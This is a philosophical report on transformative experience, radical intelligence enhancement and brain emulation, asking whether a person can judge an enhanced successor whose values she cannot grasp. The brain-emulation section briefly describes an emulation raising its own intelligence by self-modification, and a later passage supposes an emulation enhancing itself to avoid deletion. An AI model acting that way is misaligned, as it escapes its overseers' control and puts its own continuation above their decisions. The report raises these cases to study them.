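# Transformative experience and judging a future self whose values one cannot yet grasp

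## What is a transformative experience, and who is judging whom?

A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the usual example; others are emigrating, going to war and falling seriously ill. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form; her *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) is the opening chapter of the book *Transformative Experience*. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since written extensively about it.

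A very large gain in intelligence may be a transformative experience. Nobody has had such a gain, but writers on human enhancement and brain emulation take the prospect seriously. Whoever decides on the change cannot yet think as the resulting mind will, so it is unclear how they could tell, even in principle, whether that mind would still care about what they care about.

### Two ways to be transformed

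Paul calls an experience "transformative" only if it is both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, and the person could not have learned this without having the experience. It is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences or point of view. The entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also includes changes in values, priorities and life goals.

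The standard example of the epistemic kind comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has read all the science of colour and heard other people describe it. When someone lets her out and she sees a red fire engine, she learns what it is like to see red, which no further reading would have taught her. Jackson used the story to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul sets that dispute aside and takes from the story only the modest point that experience gives Mary the ability to imagine red, which she could not get otherwise. David Lewis had already argued in "What Experience Teaches" that abilities of this sort are what Mary gains, and Paul's account owes a good deal to that paper. Seeing a colour need not change what anybody lives for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia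 of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives a first colour and a first taste of vegemite as examples of experiences that are probably epistemic only.

Personal change without anything epistemically new is harder to find, because experiences that change a person's life this much are usually also unfamiliar. Parenthood can be an example for someone who already knows what it is like. Elizabeth Harman objected to Paul that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, almost as a parent would, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that Harman might in that case have known already, so that having a first child would not have been transformative for her. But even if a woman with that history does already know, she may find after having a child that her career and her own safety matter much less to her than they did. Her core preferences would then have changed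 even though she learned nothing new about what parenthood is like.

For most people a first child does both. New parents discover an attachment that they could not have imagined, and they rebuild their priorities around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the novelist Zadie Smith, who wrote of a "strange admixture of terror, pain, and delight". Paul's vampire example has the same structure in an unfamiliar setting. You have one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and for ever. You would gain immortal strength and new senses, but you would have to drink blood and keep out of the sun. All your friends have already done it. They tell you that they would never go back, that life has a purpose it lacked before, and that they cannot explain this to a mere human. You cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one. You also cannot simply take your friends' word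 for it, because their enthusiasm rests on the preferences they now have as vampires. Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like to live.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit had identified the personal half of this problem in a 2006 paper on what she called big decisions. She argued that because these decisions tend to transform the person who makes them, the ordinary standards of rational choice do not readily apply. The person judges the result by different beliefs and desires before and after the change, and it is not obvious which should count.

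Many philosophers think the claim that one "cannot know what it is like" is too strong, even for parenthood. Meena Krishnamurthy points out that babysitting, or raising a cat, has elements in common with raising a child. Nathaniel Sharadin observes that new parents can expect to be short of sleep and money, which are conditions philosophy graduate students already know well. Amy Kind holds that imagination comes in degrees, so a person with enough of it could build on an evening's babysitting to imagine being a parent. Nomy Arpaly attributes the difficulty to our poor imaginations, because details fail to occur to us. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

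All these replies assume that people can learn about a new experience from ones they have already had, but for some experiences they can learn hardly anything this way. Paul's example is a man, deaf from birth and at home in the Deaf community, who is considering a cochlear implant. He has no equivalent of the babysitting a prospective parent can do.

Other people's reports also help less than one might hope. Sarah Moss imagines that half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her own chance is a half, because for all she knows she belongs to the second group. Paul accepts that science and friends' advice give the chooser some information, but holds that it is incomplete. This concession matters because what it is like to be a future self is only one of the things a person might want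 to know about that self.

### Enhancement, moderate and radical

In philosophy, enhancement usually means using technology to raise a human ability beyond its normal level, rather than to cure a disease or repair an injury. Glasses that correct poor sight are treatment, while a drug that let a healthy student remember every page she read would be an enhancement.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), divides enhancements by how far they go. A *moderate* enhancement raises an ability to a level within, or close to, what is currently possible for human beings. A *radical* enhancement raises it far beyond that. The yardstick is the species, and where the individual started makes no difference. If a person of average ability woke up with the mathematical gifts of Emmy Noether, the change in her would be enormous, and on Agar's definition it would still be moderate.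 There have been people like that. Others worked beside them, quarrelled with them and wrote down what they were like. A radically enhanced mind has no such predecessors, so the person who is thinking of becoming one has no friends to ask and no group of earlier cases to draw odds from. (The line is vague, of course. Between "close to" and "far beyond" lies a stretch that Agar's definitions do not settle.)

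Agar judges whether an enhancement is radical by what human beings can do, whereas Paul judges whether an experience is transformative by what the particular person has lived through. A cochlear implant gives a deaf man no more than ordinary human hearing, so it isn't radical in Agar's sense, but it may well transform him.

### Brain emulation

Most of the philosophy of enhancement concerns drugs, genes and implants, but brain emulation raises the problem more sharply. A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast it with a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary, which may copy the diarist's style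 and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The same should be true of values. The model would repeat the values the diarist professed, while a faithful emulation would hold the values she actually had, for the same underlying reasons.

Modelling a human brain "remains out of reach", according to Januszewski and Jain (2026). In September 2026, their *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, but a human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many.

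Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, and models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviour. But Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity. He says this is because wiring alone does not carry enough information, and he proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

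So the case is hypothetical, and may stay so for a long time. It is still useful because an emulation would be a program, and so far easier to alter than a brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* treats a true human emulation as, in a sense, a mostly trustworthy artificial intelligence, and describes how it might raise its own intelligence by modifying itself. It would then be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. If people had trusted it because it began as a particular person, they would now want to know whether that person's values had survived the modifications. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions in passing that emulations could provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but an emulation whose values had shifted unnoticed would be unreliable for that purpose.

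An emulation could also go wrong before anyone enhanced it. According to the essay on net harm, if engineers filled the gaps in their knowledge of the brain with their own learning algorithms, the result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge into something alien. A perfect copy that is changed by the extra intelligence is a harder case for philosophy than this failure of copying.

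### The original and the successor

In this report, the *original* is the person or emulation before the enhancement, who has to make the judgement. The *successor* is the enhanced mind that the original becomes, or that someone makes from a copy of the original.

It matters whether the original becomes the successor or is copied. An original who becomes the successor has to judge in advance, and afterwards only the successor is left to report how it went. The successor will remember having been the original, but its verdict has the same weakness as the vampires' verdict. Its memory may also be a poor guide to the original's experience. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, drawing on work by Olivia Bailey, raises the possibility that a transformation also takes away access to what one's earlier experiences were like. Copying is better for the original, who is still there and can question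 the successor and watch what it does for years, but may not understand its answers.

There are at least five things the original might want to do:

- imagine what it is like to be the successor
- predict what the successor will choose
- describe what the successor values
- tell whether those values are the same as the original's own
- tell whether any change in them is acceptable

Predicting what someone will do, imagining their experience, and knowing what they value are different abilities, though the word "understand" can refer to any of them. Mary, still in her black-and-white room, can predict which objects other people will call red and what drivers do at a red light, but she cannot imagine red. A clerk who has watched a manager refuse every request for leave in August can predict the next refusal without knowing what the manager is trying to protect. A patient may know that her surgeon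 wants her to live without being able to predict any of the cuts the surgeon will make.

Telling whether two sets of values are the same requires knowing both, and the original may know her own less well than she thinks. Conduct is a poor guide to values. Suppose the original gives a tenth of her income to famine relief and the successor gives nothing to it. The successor may have stopped caring about hungry people, or it may have concluded that crop research feeds more of them and given its money to that instead. Continued giving would also be weak evidence of shared values, since the successor might be doing it for its reputation.

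A change in values need not be a loss. An original who cares mostly about her compatriots may have a successor who cares as much about foreigners, and the original might be glad to learn of the change. People even deliberately try to acquire values they do not yet fully grasp, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. So an original who insisted that none of her values change would rule out something people ordinarily regard as growing up.

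Of the tasks in the list, Paul's argument directly concerns only imagining. The human in the vampire story cannot imagine being a vampire, but already knows that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens, avoid sunlight, and would not go back to being human. That is enough to make some predictions and to start describing what vampires value. But the human's vampire friends also say that they now understand reality in a way they could not before, and the human may have no idea what they mean. If some of what a vampire values can only be expressed in terms that one has to be a vampire to grasp, then the human cannot fully describe those values either. Comparing and approving would probably be difficult too, since it is hard to compare or approve of something one cannot describe. If the successor's values can be expressed in terms the original already has, the original might be in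 a position to vouch for the successor without ever knowing what it is like to be the successor.

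## Would a large gain in intelligence be a transformative experience?

Nobody has undergone a radical enhancement, so the case that one would be transformative has to rest on comparisons. Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) collect the main ones in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, where they argue that nobody could rationally choose certain enhancements. They have in mind dramatic increases in cognitive ability or moral feeling, and the merging of several minds into one. They do not think most enhancements would be transformative.

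### Beetles, astronauts and an IQ of 500

A person about to lose a leg can read about others who have lost one, but a person offered an IQ of 500 would have no earlier cases to consult, because no human has ever had an IQ that high. Lyreskog and McKeown compare this with humanity's position before the first astronauts flew. But a lack of testimony does not show that an experience would be new in kind. For example, nobody has ever counted aloud to a trillion, yet anyone can say with some confidence that it would be dull.

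They take a more extreme comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, involving a being as far above you in cognitive sophistication as you are above a beetle. Most people will be unable to conceive of either such a being or the difference between their own experience and a beetle's. But human beings also differ from beetles in their language, senses, bodies and long childhood, so the comparison leaves open how much of the difference in experience is due to intelligence alone.

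Shared minds raise a similar difficulty. An uploaded person might have no ordinary body, be practically immortal, and be able to merge with other minds until they thought as one. Lyreskog and McKeown think such an existence is impossible to comprehend, and they may well be right. But it would be just as strange if the merged mind were no more intelligent than its members were before.

Many astronauts who have seen the whole Earth from space report what writers on spaceflight call the overview effect, an unexpected feeling of connection with humankind and nature that they struggle to describe. In one set of interviews that Lyreskog and McKeown cite, astronauts had come to regard the Earth as something like a mother or a sacred object, and were more determined to protect it. Decades of such reports do not seem to have weakened the effect on later crews. The change is not always welcome. After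 returning from the Moon, Buzz Aldrin found that there was "no project worth pouring myself into", and he struggled with alcoholism for years. Seeing the Earth from space may not have been the cause, since he had also just finished one of the most ambitious jobs anyone has ever had. The overview effect is good evidence that an experience can change what people care about even when others have described it to them. It is weaker evidence about gains in intelligence because, as far as anyone knows, the astronauts did not become more intelligent.

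The last comparison is with people who have very little moral feeling. One person diagnosed with psychopathy told an interviewer that they feel emotions at between zero and two on a dial of ten, where most people feel them at seven or eight. Kent Kiehl, who studies psychopathy and violent crime, has described people with the maximum score on the standard checklist as completely free from conscience. If such a person acquired ordinary moral feeling, they would experience a whole side of life that was new to them. Lyreskog and McKeown infer that an equally large step up from the ordinary level would also be transformative. Some philosophers have proposed such a step, which would make people feel for distant strangers what they now feel for those close to them.

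The inference is weaker than it looks, because gaining more of something one already has is unlike gaining it for the first time. A woman who loves her brother has some idea of what it would be like to love a stranger as much, though she probably has little idea of what it would be like to love everyone on the evening news that way. Her priorities would almost certainly change, so the personal half of the argument is stronger than the epistemic half. But this enhancement, too, is of feeling, and a person could have it without reasoning any better.

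### Asking people to imagine it

Tubig and Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience*, came to the question by accident. They were interviewing people at risk of dementia, all of whom had seen the disease in a close relative, about the ethics of using deep brain stimulation to enhance the mind. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small currents to part of the brain. Doctors use the treatment mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, but it might one day enhance healthy people. The interviewees watched short videos about imaginary devices. One device would improve short-term memory so much that users could remember long grocery lists and do without a calendar, and it might give them a better memory than anyone they knew.

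Interviewees could usually say what they thought of such devices in general, but they had trouble when asked how they themselves would experience one. One said that getting back the memory of a 20-year-old would be "whoa, cool", but said of anything beyond that, "I have no idea what that would be like." Others found the experience hard to picture at all. Some asked for details, such as whether yesterday's memories would still be there tomorrow. Others compared the devices to pacemakers, hearing aids, or the glasses in science-fiction films that identify people approaching the wearer.

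At first Tubig and Klein suspected that their method was flawed because the videos contained too little information. They came to think that in some cases no amount of information would be enough, because the interviewees had no earlier experience to build on.

The interviews give this only modest support. Tubig and Klein write that "some" interviewees had difficulty, without giving a count, and the study was still under way. According to their endnotes, the quotations also come from an earlier study of devices intended as therapy. *Views of stakeholders at risk for dementia about deep brain stimulation* (Klein, Montes Daza and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe that study. The researchers interviewed 34 people, 24 of them women and 20 with graduate degrees, for 78 minutes on average. They wanted to learn what people at risk hoped and feared from the devices, not to test the limits of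 imagination.

The memory device is also too modest to be a radical enhancement in Agar's sense. It would give someone a better memory for groceries than anyone they know, but a person with a notepad already knows what it is like to remember everything on a shopping list. If interviewees had trouble imagining even this, part of the reason may be that any unfamiliar life is hard to describe on the spot.

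Some of the people Klein and colleagues interviewed foresaw that being less able to forget could be a burden. One worried that a device might "affect your ability to forget things you want to forget", and others mentioned memories of the Holocaust and of sexual abuse. Tubig and Klein quote a woman, known in the medical literature as AJ, who has an extraordinary memory for the events of her own life. She describes it as a film that never stops, running alongside whatever she is doing, and she finds it a burden. The interviewees had identified this problem without having such a memory, even if they could not have imagined what AJ's days are like for her.

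In the same endnotes, Tubig and Klein dispute Paul's view that people who have not had a transformative experience have no access to what it is like. They point out that dementia can be transformative too, and that it would be odd to say that a daughter who has lived with her father's dementia knows no more about it than a stranger does. A childless friend who moves in with new parents and helps to raise the baby also learns something about parenthood. If they are right, living with someone who is having an experience gives some access to it. An original who will become the successor cannot gain access this way, because there is no radically enhanced person to live with. But an original whose copy has been enhanced could live with the successor and might, like the friend, learn something about what its life is like.

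### Six kinds of gain

Tubig and Klein say that whether an enhancement transforms a person depends on which ability it raises and by how much. "Intelligence" covers several abilities, and an engineer working on a brain emulation might be able to raise one without changing the others.

One way to gain intelligence is to think faster. An emulation on faster hardware could have the same thoughts it would have had anyway, only sooner, and its thinking might feel just as it always had. The outside world would seem to slow down. At a thousand times normal speed, a friend who took ten seconds to answer a question would keep the emulation waiting for nearly three hours. That would be lonely, but everyone knows what waiting is like. The emulation's values would be more at risk, because it would live through a thousand years of its own time in one calendar year. Few people care about quite the same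 things at sixty as at twenty, and nobody knows what a thousand years would do to a person's values. That risk comes from the length of the life rather than the speed of thought, so an emulation that ran fast for only an afternoon would have little reason to fear for its values.

Whether a better memory would be transformative depends largely on whether the person controls it. Being able to remember any list at will would be like carrying a very good notebook. AJ's memories come involuntarily, which seems to be a different way of living. Tubig and Klein suggest that people might value a meeting with a stranger differently if they could recall every detail of it months later. Grudges might also last longer. Some people with memories like AJ's say they are prone to depression and anxiety because they cannot let go of traumatic events.

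Most people have had better concentration on their best days, but not the ability to follow ten conversations at once, which might well be a new kind of experience. Either could change what a person does, because people act on what they notice. A nurse who noticed every patient in pain, instead of one in three, would spend her shift differently, but she would still be acting on the same concern for her patients.

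Better reasoning brings new conclusions but not necessarily new sensations. Those conclusions can give someone reason to revise her values. Suppose someone who loves dogs and eats pork realizes she has no good reason to treat dogs and pigs differently. She may start to care about pigs, but she would be just as consistent if she stopped caring about dogs. Her greater intelligence does not by itself determine which she will do. That depends on what else she cares about and how strongly, so two people with the same gain in reasoning could change in opposite directions.

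The beetle comparison is strongest for new concepts. A person with no concept of an ecosystem can enjoy a wood, but cannot want to protect the ecosystem in it. Acquiring a concept gives people new things to care about, and may show them that an old concern rested on a confusion. Ordinary learning does this all the time, usually without transforming anyone; most people who learn calculus carry on much as before. But a radically enhanced mind might have concepts that no teacher could convey to an unenhanced person. If so, the unenhanced person would be in something like Mary's position, and would not even know what the missing concepts were about. After the enhancement, they might keep all their old values, but they would have to divide their time and money between those and new ones they could not have described before.

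A new kind of feeling comes closest to being transformative by its nature. It would be as new to the person as red was to Mary, and it would also make them want something. But it is the hardest of the six to count as intelligence, and a mind might become far better at mathematics without any new kind of feeling.

So a large gain in intelligence need not be transformative. It probably would be if it took someone far beyond the human range, because it is hard to see how a person could reason that much better without also acquiring concepts that were previously out of reach. Agar also regards radical enhancement as transformative, and as bad for the person who chooses it. But the argument that a gain in intelligence would change a person's values is weaker than the argument that it would bring a new kind of experience. In the first five cases, values change only indirectly, through a longer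 life or through what the person remembers, notices, concludes or can conceive of. Even a new feeling may not change a person's values, as some patients with electrodes in their brains have found.

### What deep brain stimulation does to personality and values

*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* describes one such patient, a 70-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. After surgeons implanted the electrodes, he became hypersexual and insisted on gratification from his partner. Once satisfied, he went "back to his normal self" and had to face his inability to control urges he did not want. The stimulation had given him a powerful new desire, but he apparently still disapproved of it. Apathy, another known side effect, may affect a patient's values as well as his desires. One questionnaire for measuring it asks whether the patient has lost interest in things that used to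 be fun or important. Someone who no longer finds anything important may have lost some of his values, or at least stopped being moved by them.

Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. Early reports of unwanted changes set off a long ethical debate, but most of the publications in it were not based on empirical data, according to the *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. Among the empirical studies, *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports on 40 patients who filled in personality questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Their persistence scores fell, and their relatives rated them as more inclined to act without forethought. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers asked 49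 patients and their care partners about the characteristics each patient most feared losing, but both groups rated these characteristics as stronger after the operation. The two results are compatible, since patients may become more impulsive and also, in their own view, funnier or more affectionate.

Neither result shows that the current itself was responsible. Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and personality, because it affects brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgment, according to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, list the lack of randomised trials among the research's general weaknesses. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation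 and Personality*, doubt that even the trials their opponents call for could show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. The lack of an agreed scholarly definition of personality, noted in the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*, makes the question harder to settle.

A change in personality is not necessarily a change in values. *Personality traits and personal values*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found consistent links between the two, though most were not large. There is less evidence about changes in values themselves. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi (2019) interviewed ten men who had had the operation, and the men described reappraising their values and their future. But someone whose symptoms ease after years of illness has good reason to rethink his life, regardless of how the stimulation affects his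 brain.

Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder may even aim to change the person. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests that when the obsessive thoughts subside, patients can behave more as they want to. An observer who went by behaviour alone might then conclude that a patient's values had changed, when the patient had only become able to act on values they already held.

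Deep brain stimulation does not make people vastly more intelligent, so none of this shows what a radical enhancement would do, but it gives an idea of how hard the original's task would be. These patients are ordinary people whose families have known them for decades and whose doctors can question them before and after treatment, yet researchers still disagree about how much they have changed.

### Do more intelligent people have different values?

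Another approach is to compare people who already differ in intelligence. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, used the test results of 15,552 Australian adults applying for jobs. Those with higher general intelligence tended to care more about self-direction, benevolence and universalism, which mean roughly thinking for oneself, helping those close to one, and caring about all people and nature. They tended to care less about security, tradition and conformity.

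Hedrih (2024) points out in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* that all the associations were weak. They were stronger for verbal ability, which people build up by learning, than for abstract reasoning, so they may partly reflect schooling and reading. An enhancement that improved a person's reasoning without teaching them anything might not have the same effect on their values. Job applicants also have a motive to present themselves as independent and kind.

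Other studies of intelligence and morality give mixed results. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) found that, among 1,320 British adults, those of higher ability endorsed basic moral intuitions less strongly. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who reject strong moral intuitions may be drawn to intellectual pursuits, as PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations* notes. People of higher ability do not seem to behave worse. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher on a military test were 40 percent more likely to give to charity and 31 percent more likely to vote. In three studies of moral dilemmas, *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019)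 found no relation between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several others.

Upbringing also matters. More intelligent people tend to trust others more, but the link is much weaker in lower-income countries, according to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*. The researchers attribute this to people in harsh surroundings having fewer chances to learn that trusting others is beneficial. If they are right, how a gain in intelligence changes someone's attitudes may depend on their surroundings, and a successor's surroundings might be very unusual.

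All these studies compare different people. None follows one person whose intelligence went up, which is the case the original has to judge.

They also cover only a narrow range of intelligence. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 500 would be almost 27 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the normal curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above it. Suppose, for illustration, that each standard deviation of intelligence went with a tenth of a standard deviation more universalism. Multiplying that by 27 would give a worthless estimate of the successor's universalism, because nobody has any evidence that the relationship stays linear that far.

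Some trends do not continue beyond the range in which they were observed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out that a giant ten times as tall as a man, with the same proportions, would weigh a thousand times as much, but his bones would have only a hundred times the cross-section. His thighs would break when he took a step. Nobody could learn this from a survey of tall and short people.

Everyone in these studies also has a human brain and a body that needs food and sleep, and grew up depending on other people. Those shared conditions may keep the values of more and less intelligent people similar. An enhanced emulation might lack several of them, so the original can't conclude from the weak correlations among humans that its successor's values would stay close to its own, or that its successor would be kinder.

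## Can it be rational to choose to become a mind one cannot imagine?

Paul raises two problems for a person offered a radical enhancement, and they need different answers. First, she may be unable to tell how good her successor's life would be. Second, even if she knew exactly how the successor would rate that life, the rating would be based on values the enhancement had given it, and she would have to decide how much that rating should count.

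### The step that fails

On the standard theory of rational choice, a person should take the option with the highest expected value. Villiger (2024), in the survey *Transformative Experience*, breaks the procedure into four steps. The person takes one option and puts a value on each of its possible outcomes. She estimates how probable each outcome is. She multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products, which gives the option's expected value. Then she does the same for every other option and picks the highest. In symbols,

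V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

where V(a) is the expected value of option a, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if she takes that option, and U(a, s), the *utility*, is how much she values the outcome. Suppose rain is as likely as not. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather. Going without has an expected value of 5, so she should take the umbrella.

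According to Paul, a person facing a transformative experience cannot carry out the first step. Part of what an outcome is worth to someone depends on what it is like to live it, and Paul calls this part its *subjective value*. To find it, the person has to imagine living the outcome, which she cannot do if she has never experienced anything of the kind. She therefore cannot assign a value to that outcome or an expected value to the option that leads to it, so she cannot compare that option with her others. Paul argues that the things she does know about, such as money or the good she could do, do not settle the matter either, because the unknown part could be so good or so bad that it outweighs them all.

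The argument applies to people who reason their way to a decision. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines taking an umbrella only because Mary Poppins would. Some theorists would call this choice rational if it happens to have the highest expected value, because they assess only what a person chooses and not how she reached the decision. On their view, someone could rationally choose a transformative experience without knowing that her choice was rational, so the view is little help to a person who still has to decide.

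Lyreskog and McKeown turn Paul's point into an argument about enhancement with three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the person choosing considers enough substantial information.
2. By definition, nobody can get enough of this information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences, or lead to them.

They conclude that it can be impossible, even in principle, to choose rationally to enhance oneself. They call a choice rational if it serves the person's own values, so they leave open whether an enhancement might be good for society. They do not want to ban enhancements, since people are free to have children without knowing what parenthood will be like. They would rather give people considering a transformative enhancement a network of others to help them decide.

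Lyreskog and McKeown illustrate the first premise with a game show. You want to win as much money as possible and must choose between an orange, fluffy box that makes a faint noise and a shiny purple one that makes a loud noise. One holds much more money than the other, but you can't tell which from what you know about them. Lyreskog and McKeown say that you cannot choose rationally between them. A decision theorist would more likely say that the boxes have the same expected value, so either choice is rational. If the host then mentions that purple boxes always hold the bigger prize, you should obviously take the purple one, although you still have no idea how much is in it. The example therefore casts some doubt on the second premise, because one reliable fact about value can be enough for a rational choice, however little else a person knows.

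In a footnote, Lyreskog and McKeown ask whether refusing an enhancement would be any more rational than accepting it. They think it can be, because a person who stays as she is knows what that life is like and how much she values it. They concede that someone might argue otherwise. That objection looks right if rational choice requires comparing expected values, because a person who cannot put a value on one option cannot say that the other is better. Paul's argument, if it works, therefore counts against refusing an enhancement as much as against accepting one.

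### Uncertainty, testimony and discovery

Yoaav Isaacs denies that transformative choices pose a special problem. As Villiger explains the reply, standard decision theory says that people choose by their current preferences, and they do not need to consult their utilities to know what they prefer. On this view, a transformative choice is just a choice made under great uncertainty.

Pettigrew shows how someone might calculate the expected value of such a choice. A prospective parent does not know whether being a parent will be worth −12, 3 or 10 to him, so he assigns a probability to each possibility, as he would to rain and sunshine. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, parenthood would have an expected value of 3.5. Similar reasoning answers the worry that the unknown part of the value might outweigh everything else. If living as the mind she would become could be wonderful or terrible,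 and a person has no more reason to expect one than the other, the two possibilities cancel out, and she can decide based on what she does know.

Paul accepts that people can set the problem up this way and even come up with probabilities, but she objects to where the probabilities come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream has eaten both, so he can imagine each and consult his own reaction. A prospective parent has to rely on what happened to other people. Paul thinks that a choice made this way is not authentic, because the parent has not looked at the future from his own point of view. Villiger adds that on Paul's account the choice would be inauthentic even if someone miraculously knew what an outcome would be worth to him without having imagined it. But that person has every number needed for the calculation, so Paul can no longer object that he is ignorant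 of the outcome's value. Her objection rests on an ideal of how people should make the large decisions in their lives, which some philosophers reject. John Campbell, for one, thinks that the ideal gives too much weight to knowing what things are like and too little to matters outside the person's own experience.

Another reply is that people can learn what an experience is worth from those who have had it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it afterwards. It seems rational to look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul responds that anyone who looks for this reason is not choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and that in personal decisions people have to assign the values themselves. Many prospective parents do try to picture their future lives and choose on that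 basis, so she is right about how they would like to choose, but it does not follow that looking in the box is irrational.

Harman (2015) makes a similar case about motherhood in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She argues that even a woman who could not imagine motherhood could choose rationally by relying on what mothers tell her about its value. Harman also discusses the objection that parents may be unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist. A mother can be glad of that even if having a child was a poor decision.

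Paul's own solution is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the experience is like. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that many people love and many others detest, cannot say whether she would enjoy it, but she can say whether she wants to find out. Paul calls the value of finding out, whether the experience turns out to be good or bad, its *revelatory value*. On this account, a couple can rationally choose to have a child or remain childless based on whether they want to know what parenthood is like.

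Few philosophers have accepted Paul's solution, which depends on ignoring everything about the outcome except the discovery. Pettigrew points out that eating a durian and discovering the taste of durian are the same act with the same outcomes, so describing the choice differently changes nothing. Pettigrew also sees no better reason to consider only the discovery than to consider only the outcome's moral value, or to leave out only what the person cannot know. Villiger collects further objections. If the unknown subjective value might outweigh money and morality, it might outweigh the value of discovery too. A desire for discovery also does not help someone choose between two new experiences. For example, an original who could have either a new sense or a new kind of feeling would discover something in both cases.

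Revelatory value may still be enough to make the choice rational for some people. Lyreskog and McKeown allow that a person whose main aim is to explore new states of mind could rationally choose a transformative enhancement, as some people take psychedelic drugs to experience something they cannot foresee. They add that advocates of enhancement seldom give this reason. Advocates usually promise longer lives, better science and better behaviour.

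### When nobody has gone first

The first person to undergo a radical enhancement could not rely on testimony from anyone who had already undergone it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, calls the choice "doubly unknown" because it is both transformative and untried.

Someone in this position could still treat the choice as ordinary uncertainty, but the probabilities would rest on very little. In Pettigrew's example, an applicant who knows that only 12 per cent of adoption applications succeed can set his own chances at 0.12. No such figure exists for a radical enhancement. Two careful people could assign opposite probabilities without either making an identifiable mistake. Nor could they simply assume that wonderful and terrible outcomes are equally likely. That assumption is natural for the two boxes on the game show, because nothing favours either box, but the good and bad outcomes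 of an enhancement have no such symmetry. There may also be outcomes that the original cannot describe at all, and so cannot list. Decision theorists call this problem awareness growth.

By contrast, someone who chooses enhancement for the sake of discovery doesn't need reports from people who have already been enhanced. The first enhanced person would discover more than anyone who came later with some idea of what to expect. But few people want discovery whatever the consequences, which might include no longer caring about their children.

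Better reasons for enhancement may have nothing to do with what the successor's life is like. Blackford mentions Jonathan Glover's 1984 suggestion that human beings may one day reach the limit of what their minds can understand about the universe, and that their descendants might then be thankful if somebody had decided in advance to raise it. A researcher who wants to cure malaria might also want a successor clever enough to do it, and she need not know what that successor's life would feel like. Paul herself accepts that moral stakes can properly decide some choices, and several of her critics think such reasons are often enough, except for people who care only about what experiences feel like.

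A bad enough alternative can also make it rational to choose a change one cannot fully imagine. McKinnon, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, points out that many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. They can rationally decide to transition without knowing exactly what it will be like. An emulation might reason the same way about an enhancement if its owner would otherwise delete it.

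So it can sometimes be rational to choose to become a successor without knowing what being it is like, even for the first person to make that choice. But the malaria researcher's reason depends on the successor still wanting to cure malaria. A successor with no interest in the disease would be no use to her, however brilliant or happy it was.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

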